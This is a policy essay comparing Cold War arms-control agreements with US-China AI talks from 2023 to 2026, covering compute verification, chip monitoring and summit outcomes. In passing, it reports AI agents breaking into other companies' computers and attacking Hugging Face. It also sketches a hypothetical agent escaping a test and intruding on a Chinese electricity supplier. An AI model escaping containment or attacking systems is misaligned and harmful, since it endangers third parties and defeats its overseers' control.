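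### Fear, parity, satellites and scientists

Fear helped produce the agreements of 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach Kennedy in full and in English, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement eight months later. In a recollection published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, remembered Kennedy as "a steely cold warrior" whom the crisis had made passionate about arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the crisis as evidence that a severe shared threat can make even rivals cooperate quickly. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI because it suggests that governments may not act until they have narrowly escaped disaster.

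Rough equality mattered more for some agreements than for others. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, yet the two countries agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban because neither measure locked in the American lead. In 1967 McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, but Kosygin could not see what was wrong with defending one's own people. Serious talks on limiting missiles did not begin until 1969, by which time the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in ICBMs.

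Satellites made the 1972 limits possible. Missile silos and submarines under construction are large enough to photograph from space, so each country could count the other's launchers without asking permission. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that treaties from SALT I onwards explicitly allowed this kind of monitoring and forbade interference with it.

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow such a radar. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty. Biologists working in secret could break the 1972 ban on biological weapons without building anything that a satellite would recognise.

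Scientists from both sides also talked to each other when their governments would not, through the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that these contacts changed Soviet policy. In 1962, for example, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors as a partial substitute for inspectors, and Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. Soviet scientists who had heard years of American arguments against missile defence later repeated those arguments to their own leaders.

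Evangelista's evidence is strongest on how ideas travelled. It is harder to show that those ideas changed Soviet policy, because the Soviet Union had other reasons to limit its missile defences, which were expensive and did not work very well. Soviet scientists had influence only when the leadership wanted to listen, as Mikhail Gorbachev did. In 1986 he let a private American environmental group set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, although the Reagan administration had no interest in a test ban at the time.

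A similar exchange has begun on AI. In November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). The group includes Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critic who called the race story a dangerous fiction. The paper describes ways to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that the other country could check, through oversight, technical proofs or infrastructure monitoring. It says some of these are much closer to ready than others.

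### Whether softer words had to come first

Kennedy's speech at American University on June 10, 1963 is the best evidence for softening the language before reaching an agreement. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, and said that no social system was so evil that its people lacked virtue. The Soviet government let its state-controlled newspapers reprint the speech, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Khrushchev accepted a limited test ban three weeks later.

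In the speech, Kennedy also pledged to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same, as the Arms Control Association notes. The two leaders had already agreed in secret messages to hold high-level talks, so the speech announced the negotiations but did not bring them about. Khrushchev's quarrel with China, which was becoming an open break that summer, gave him another motive to negotiate.

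Kennedy also kept making the ideological argument. In the same speech he called Communism deeply repugnant because it denied personal freedom. On June 26 he told a crowd in West Berlin that people who thought they could work with the Communists should come and see the city. Khrushchev made his offer six days after this harsh speech, which casts doubt on the idea that the earlier, conciliatory one made him willing to sign.

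Under Reagan, harsh rhetoric and arms negotiations overlapped. In November 1981 he offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, an offer that became the basis of the INF Treaty. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. Soviet negotiators kept meeting the Americans for eight more months and left only in November 1983, when the first of the new missiles arrived in West Germany, so they were reacting to the missiles more than to the phrase.

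Reagan softened his language in January 1984, in a speech about what ordinary Russians and Americans had in common. Several things may have prompted it, including an election year and reports that Soviet officials had feared a NATO exercise might be cover for a real attack. Soviet leaders dismissed the speech as propaganda. Little changed until Gorbachev took office in March 1985, wanting to spend less on weapons. Reagan did not say that "evil empire" belonged to another era until he visited Moscow in May 1988, after signing the INF Treaty.

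Defenders of the framing can point out that Reagan, the American president most hostile to Moscow in the later Cold War, signed the treaty that went furthest, the INF Treaty. His reputation probably helped him win Senate approval, by 93 votes to 5, because a president known for wanting good relations with Moscow would have had more trouble persuading senators that he had not been fooled. Some conservatives also credit Reagan's pressure with forcing Gorbachev to bargain, though Gorbachev had economic reasons to want a deal anyway.

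Critics can reply that leaders had to set the framing aside to reach agreements, which is true of one part of it. In May 1972, three weeks after Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, he and Leonid Brezhnev signed a statement of principles in Moscow, agreeing that differences in ideology and social systems need not prevent normal relations. When Reagan and Gorbachev first met, in Geneva in November 1985, they jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won" and promised not to seek military superiority.

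Each government still thought the other's system was wrong, but they stopped saying, at least in what they signed, that one system had to defeat the other. In Geneva in 1985 they promised not to seek military superiority. Both kept looking for advantages in practice, so the promise was partly for show. A government can call its rival oppressive and still sign a treaty that leaves the rival in power, but such a treaty is much harder to reconcile with the demand that one side must win. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called for "robust military superiority", the same goal that Reagan had renounced on paper in Geneva.

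Bad relations sometimes stopped an agreement. Carter and Brezhnev signed a second SALT treaty in 1979, which would have set a combined limit on missiles and bombers. Ratification was in doubt even before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, because some senators thought the treaty favoured Moscow. After the invasion, in January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. That the invasion finally stopped it suggests that a rival's conduct matters more to ratification than how either side describes the other.

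### How much the agreements changed

The most serious objection to citing these agreements is that the arms race continued. The Soviet stockpile grew roughly tenfold between the test ban of 1963 and its peak in 1986, when the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons. The two governments mostly gave up things they could do without. In 1963 both had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, and they then moved testing underground and increased it, as EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* records. The test ban still spared people a great deal of radioactive fallout.

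SALT I shows how an agreement can shift competition to what it doesn't restrict. It limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. By the late 1970s, this had made Americans fear an attack on their missile silos. Even the INF Treaty removed only a few per cent of the two countries' nuclear weapons. The United States left it in 2019, five years after first accusing Russia of violating it.

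The treaty banning biological weapons was the least successful, because the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme soon after signing it. Nixon had already decided that the United States did not need these weapons, so American officials saw less reason to insist on inspections. The hotline and the rules for ships required much less and were easier to keep.

A direct line of communication, fewer collisions and a limit on missile defences could all reduce the chance of war even while arsenals grew, so the number of weapons is not the only measure of the agreements. Nobody can measure how much they reduced that chance. The agreements do show that ideological enemies can cooperate on dangerous technology, which contradicts the strongest form of the critics' claim. The record supports a weaker form, that suspicion makes agreements narrower and slower.

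### Checking on computing power

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that Washington and Beijing could reach an AI agreement without trusting each other, as long as each had enough confidence that the other was constrained too. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, warns that people who borrow from nuclear history often confuse two kinds of checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects countries to see whether their civilian programmes are really civilian, while arms control inspectors check whether a rival power is keeping a bargain. An AI agreement might need both, because a government would have to control its own companies as well as satisfy the other government.

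The chips are the easiest part of AI to monitor. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make such chips or the machines that produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to data centres under supervision. Finding chips that someone has already hidden is harder. Their measure is the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip:

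- A site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, so satellites can usually find it if nobody has tried to hide it.
- A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment like that of many hospitals and hotels.
- A site with 100 of the chips fits in a shipping container.

If a government hid its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out a secret site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s. DeepSeek reportedly has about 20,000 chips of that family, so a hidden project could be as large as one of China's leading laboratories, though still far smaller than the largest American ones.

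Even after finding the chips, inspectors would need to check how they were being used. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this, any one of which could in principle work alone. Chips could keep secure records of their own activity, separate devices could record the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other three methods are whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary espionage, which could start fairly soon. The technical methods need years of development, and until then a determined government could probably get around them.

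Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often replace verification technology that does not yet exist. Verification then depends more on whether governments are willing to admit inspectors, as it did in 1963, when Khrushchev could have accepted a full test ban by admitting a few more of them.

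Daley argues that the information that proves compliance can also expose secrets, and that better AI analysis increases this risk by letting inspectors learn more from the same records. If the parties restrict what inspectors see, doubts about compliance remain, and opponents at home can use those doubts to demand even more access.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors could count missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm, and that no equivalent measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. A treaty could limit the computing power used to train a model much more easily than it could limit what the model can do.

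The lesson of SALT I is that developers would then work on whatever the treaty did not count. Scher cites a study of two well-known models, one American and one Chinese, which found that researchers had developed about half of the ideas behind them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Inspectors could not find every group of chips that small. Some ideas have to be tested at a larger scale before anyone knows whether they work, and those tests would be easier to detect. But better methods would steadily reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model, so a limit that was strict enough one year could be too loose the next.

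The INF Treaty avoided a similar problem by banning all missiles in the range it covered, whether nuclear or conventional, so inspectors did not have to tell the two kinds apart. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports one proposal to apply this lesson by making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to distinguish. Inspectors at Votkinsk needed only a few measurements to tell two similar missiles apart, but the same chips can run a hospital's software and later train a forbidden model.

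Private ownership need not prevent inspection. Governments owned the missiles, but a private company owned the plant at Magna, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors worked at its gates for 13 years. AI companies have also begun to admit outside evaluators, though for their own or their government's purposes. A Chinese inspector in an American AI laboratory would pose a risk that the inspectors at Magna did not, because a trained model is a file that someone could copy.

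AI also advances faster than diplomats negotiated these treaties. The limited test ban took five years from the first talks, SALT I took two and a half, and the INF Treaty took six. The test ban also shows that governments can finish negotiating in days once they want the same agreement and have a draft ready. Panda therefore urges experts to prepare the technical work now, even if a political agreement looks unlikely, and adds that political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones.

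Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence too early, have drafted a treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans some research. The treaty would require much more than SALT I did, because the United States would have to give up its chance of building superintelligence first.

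### A prize worth more than an agreement

The American and Soviet agreements on missiles rested on the belief that neither side could win a nuclear war, because enough of each side's weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker. Bargaining became harder when one leader hoped to escape this vulnerability. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts and even discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which Gorbachev wanted to confine to the laboratory.

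Reagan promised to share the missile shield with the Soviet Union once it worked. Gorbachev answered that the Americans would not even share milking machines. The United States was restricting technology exports to the Soviet Union at the time, as it now restricts chip sales to China, and Gorbachev had no reason to believe that it would exempt its most valuable weapon. Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt an offer to share the benefits of AI after the democracies have won, for the same reason.

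The INF Treaty became possible in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal also limit the American missile shield. Soviet scientists had been telling him that the shield would probably not work and would be cheap to counter. Once it looked less decisive, he could leave it out of the negotiations. Governments may find superintelligence harder to set aside, because no one can yet show that a lead in it would be temporary.

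Daley thinks an AI agreement is most plausible while neither country can be sure a lead would last. Both might then agree to announce very large training runs, since each would like to avoid a surprise. A country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to warn anyone. Of the three claims in the framing, the dominance claim therefore threatens an agreement most directly, and American leaders could drop it without retracting anything they have said about the Chinese Communist Party.

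Some agreements would require more than doubt about what the winner would gain. The hotline and the rules for ships worked while one side was ahead because neither country had to slow down. The American-Chinese system for reporting AI incidents is the same kind of agreement. A limit on training would be more like SALT I, which had to wait until the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. The longer lead that Amodei wants before negotiating could therefore make a limit harder to agree on.

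A Soviet leader who secretly built extra missiles might have gained an advantage, but a government that secretly trained an AI it could not control would endanger itself as well as its rival. If both governments believed this, each would have less reason to cheat and more reason to help the other with safety. Both would have to believe it strongly, because a leader who thought that only the other country's engineers would lose control would still be tempted to go ahead with the training.

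## American and Chinese talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the United States and China have talked about AI under two American presidents who describe the rivalry differently. Joe Biden often spoke of a struggle between democracies and autocracies, while Donald Trump speaks of winning and seldom mentions democracy. If casting the rivalry as a contest of political systems prevents cooperation, Biden should have had more trouble than Trump reaching agreements with Xi Jinping.

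### Talks under Biden

Britain invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, had asked the government to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, kept the invitation, and China joined the United States and more than two dozen other countries in a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The summit's most practical result came on the second day, when a smaller group agreed that governments should help to test new models before release. Nearly all the countries in that group were democracies, and it did not include China.

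Two weeks later Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. That evening Biden told reporters that he still considered Xi a dictator. China's foreign ministry called the remark extremely wrong but did not cancel the talks.

The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped prepare the chip controls, co-led the American side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars the same day. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

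In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again, in Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to give up that control, but Xi made it jointly with a president who had called him a dictator.

American conduct towards Taiwan did more harm to talks between Washington and Beijing in these years than American remarks about dictatorship. When Beijing broke off talks, the cause was usually Taiwan. It suspended several military channels in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, and talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, because of American arms sales there.

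### The September summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, but they signed nothing there (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming session as the first on AI under the Trump administration, which by September had been in office for 20 months.

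At that session, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the meeting with Trump's public statements. On September 22, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted no change in how the technology was governed, that China agreed with him, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Within hours, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

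The governments then published their results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

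The White House announced the same two measures on AI, and its fact sheet calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that both leaders had supposedly agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The two governments evidently did not need to agree on a name for the technology to set up talks about it.

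Such a channel could help if, for example, an AI agent belonging to an American company escaped from a test and broke into the computers of a Chinese electricity supplier. Chinese officials might not be able to tell from the intrusion alone whether it was an accident or an attack. A quick message explaining what the agent was and how to block it could limit the damage and remove a reason to retaliate. But this would work only if the company told Washington about the escape, Washington was willing to admit it, and Beijing believed the message.

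Neither government has said what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each would tell the other. The 1963 hotline agreement, by comparison, specified even the route of the cable. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a post that Stan quotes that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

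### Shenzhen

Bessent set out the American position on November 10, nine days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding "between our two systems", and that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. His tone was milder than in his September warnings about a Chinese victory, though he still wanted the United States to win.

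On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The spying allegations around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made chip sales especially contentious in Washington that month. China's foreign ministry called the allegations a smear. The meeting went ahead on November 19 in Shenzhen, where leaders from around the Pacific had gathered for the annual APEC summit.

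The accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed there do not match. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese version. In this account, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account mentions no agreement on military AI and no exchange of testing methods.

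The next day Bessent told CNBC that there had been an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first commitment would prevent a drone from choosing a target without a person's approval, but the second would allow it if somebody had ordered the wider operation.

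A 2012 Pentagon directive had already asked commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so even the stricter version might change little on the American side. Neither country could check the other's compliance from outside, because a satellite can photograph a drone but not the software that decides whether the drone waits for permission. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

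Reports of a further agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI are even less well supported. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) uses the phrase and also says the leaders agreed to keep the trade truce that expires in January. But a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne says that whether to keep the truce was still undecided and would apparently wait for another meeting in December. The official Chinese account does not mention the guardrails, and Bessent claimed only the military agreement.

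Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. He also kept Nvidia's H200 as the best chip China could buy.

### Race talk and regime talk

Talk of a race did not prevent these agreements. Trump agreed to the incident channel less than two weeks after his remark in Ireland about winning AI. This record does not show whether such talk would prevent a larger agreement, because neither government has offered to limit its own AI development.

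The record is less clear about the effect of framing the contest as democracy against autocracy. Trump's side obtained an incident channel and Biden's did not, as critics of the framing would expect. Trump does not divide the world by political system. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he also joined Xi and Vladimir Putin in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

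But Trump said no more about democracy in 2025 than in 2026, and his government held no AI dialogue with China in 2025, so something other than his silence on democracy must have changed. Biden's statement on nuclear weapons is also firmer in one respect than the agreement on military AI, because both governments published the statement, whereas the agreement rests on Bessent's account. AI had changed too. At the time of the Geneva talks, AI systems could barely carry out a task on their own, but by September 2026 swarms of agents had broken into other companies' computers. If such incidents had happened under Biden, he might also have secured a channel for reporting them.

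Beijing seems to care how Washington describes China's political system. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained the formula of "respect, fairness and reciprocity" that, by China's account, both leaders had agreed to. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he says that respect includes respecting each country's choice of social system, and that fairness includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". He was asking for almost the opposite of a contest between democracy and autocracy, and for something close to what Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev put in their 1972 statement of principles.

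Washington has been slower to use the word "respect". The title of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) omits it, and in November Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity". The omission may only be a matter of style. If it was deliberate, the Americans got their incident channel without giving the Chinese system even a passing endorsement.

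The government that imposed the chip restrictions of November 16 hardly talks about autocracy, and its president was about to embrace Xi at an airport. So Washington can tighten export controls without casting the rivalry as democracy against autocracy, and a change of language alone would probably not have prevented these restrictions.

### Incidents, trade and two presidents

The AI incidents of 2026 explain the content of the September agreement better than either side's statements about the other. Mythos caused alarm in the spring, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that safeguards in American models had blocked his team's request for help fighting off the attack, so the team had used an open Chinese model instead. Roytburg reports this alongside Bessent's proposal for a system of incident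 notices. But the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue in May, before the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents cannot be the whole explanation.

Trade explains much of the rest. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May summit that Beijing wanted to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. A government with that aim has reason to give Trump agreements to announce, especially ones that require little of Beijing. The AI negotiators were also the trade negotiators, and they dealt with AI in the same weeks as tariffs, coal, rare earths and chemicals for fentanyl, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists among the other business of the September summit.

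However, China did not get what it most wanted on AI. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg, but the controls were tightened in November. Three days later, Xi still called for coordination on safety. Either he valued that coordination for itself, or the truce mattered more to him than the chips did. If the truce lapses in January 2027 and Beijing keeps the incident channel open, that would suggest trade was not its only reason for having the channel.

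Asia Times (2026) reports that several Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand after signing up 28 other countries as partners on AI. Americans can as easily say that China agreed to talk because it was behind. The talks are probably easier to hold because each public can take them as a sign of the other side's weakness.

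The two leaders' personal relations also matter. Wang called their pattern of meetings and calls the "most valuable strategic asset" in the relationship. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A president who regularly called Xi's system a threat to freedom would have trouble calling him a friend. Casting AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy could therefore damage personal relations, though Biden's case suggests that it need not ruin them.

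Agreements that depend on two men also tend not to outlast them. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts looked like an attempt to make the new stability last longer. But the AI channel does not yet have a group of professionals to run it, whereas the Incidents at Sea Agreement had naval officers.

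### What rivals could safely share

In 2025, Ben Bucknall and 21 co-authors asked in which areas of technical AI safety geopolitical rivals could cooperate. They worried that joint research might help a rival build more dangerous systems, reveal sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do damage, for example by tampering with shared software. They concluded that whether cooperation is a good idea depends on the subject, and found it especially suitable for developing ways to verify claims about AI and shared protocols for doing things safely.

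A method for verifying an agreement is worth little unless both sides understand and trust it, so keeping it secret defeats its purpose. A procedure for deciding when to stop a test can be shared without showing anyone the model. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has to contain some idea of what useful help would look like.

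The table compares several possible subjects with what the governments had announced by late November 2026.

| Subject | What sharing might give away | What the governments had announced |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | A weakness in a company's systems | A channel, without a definition of an incident |
| Procedures for testing models | Little, if they stay general | An exchange that Bessent expected, with no published result |
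| Methods of verification | Some access to chips or data centres once in use | Nothing |
| Detailed tests for dangerous abilities | Hints about how to cause harm | Nothing |
| Human control of military decisions | Almost nothing | An agreement, according to Bessent |

The governments have begun with shared protocols, one of the two subjects Bucknall and his co-authors recommend, and left out verification. Dario Amodei had suggested a different order to the Security Council in September. He wanted countries to start with small bans that everyone could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and only then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing went straight to the easiest of these steps, an alert system, though only between the two of them.

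Leaving out verification makes a serious agreement harder to reach later, because governments that wanted one in 2028 would need to have started work on verification methods by now. This research would not slow either country's AI or commit either to a treaty, so rivalry is a poor reason to neglect it. Officials may fear, however, that a working method would make an agreement harder to refuse.

### Two readings of the record

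The hopeful reading is that rivals can cooperate on narrow risks whatever they call each other. China signed the Bletchley declaration, went to Geneva after the "dictator" remark, and agreed to an incident channel with an administration that had put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI plan. After the May summit, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. These first steps could lead to others as officials learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms.

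The other reading is that the agreements contain little because rivalry rules out anything that would slow either side down. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicted that future engagement would manage tensions and limit risks without addressing the core conflicts, as has happened so far. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Bessent made the same distinction, saying that human involvement in military decisions had nothing to do with competition and, in the same interview, that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against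 dangerous Chinese models.

Both readings fit events so far, and they are compatible, but they lead to different predictions. The hopeful one implies that modest agreements will lead to larger ones, while the other implies that agreements will stop at the point where one side would have to give something up. The Soviet precedent is consistent with either prediction, since nine years passed between the hotline and the first limits on missiles.

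Rivalry may also get too much of the blame for how little the talks have achieved. Trump opposes international rules on AI, whoever proposes them. His government has even asked the G20, most of whose members are American allies or partners, to leave AI alone. He would probably have refused a binding global agreement even if China had been a friendly democracy. China has not offered him a major concession either. Xi's call for human control does not commit China to anything specific, and his government has put much of its effort into the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy.

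### The cost of being seen together

Cooperating with China is politically riskier for some American politicians than for others. Conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders over his event with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, but Trump met Xi three times that year and hugged him in Shenzhen. Like Reagan with Moscow, a president who constantly promises to beat China is better protected against the charge of being soft on it than a left-wing senator who wants to regulate AI.

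Senators often get worse treatment than Sanders did, but scientists have more to lose. Through the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department looked for economic espionage and also prosecuted academics over undeclared Chinese ties. Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped every charge a year later. Other researchers could see that a Chinese collaboration might lead to arrest and prosecution even if they had done nothing wrong.

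The framing did not create this suspicion, but it makes it worse by presenting a technical meeting as contact with an enemy political system. Congress restricted NASA's work with China in 2011, long before anyone in Washington worried about AGI, and Chinese espionage against American companies is real. The framing could also deter the engineers and researchers whom any serious cooperation needs. Bessent and He can agree to open a channel, but engineers would have to decide what an incident report should contain, and how one country could check the other's data centres without stealing from them. A researcher who expects to defend a trip to Beijing before a congressional committee may decide not to go.

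Enough researchers still attend the talks for some of the work to continue. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on how the United States and China could carry out verification, at a time when the two governments were announcing nothing on the subject.
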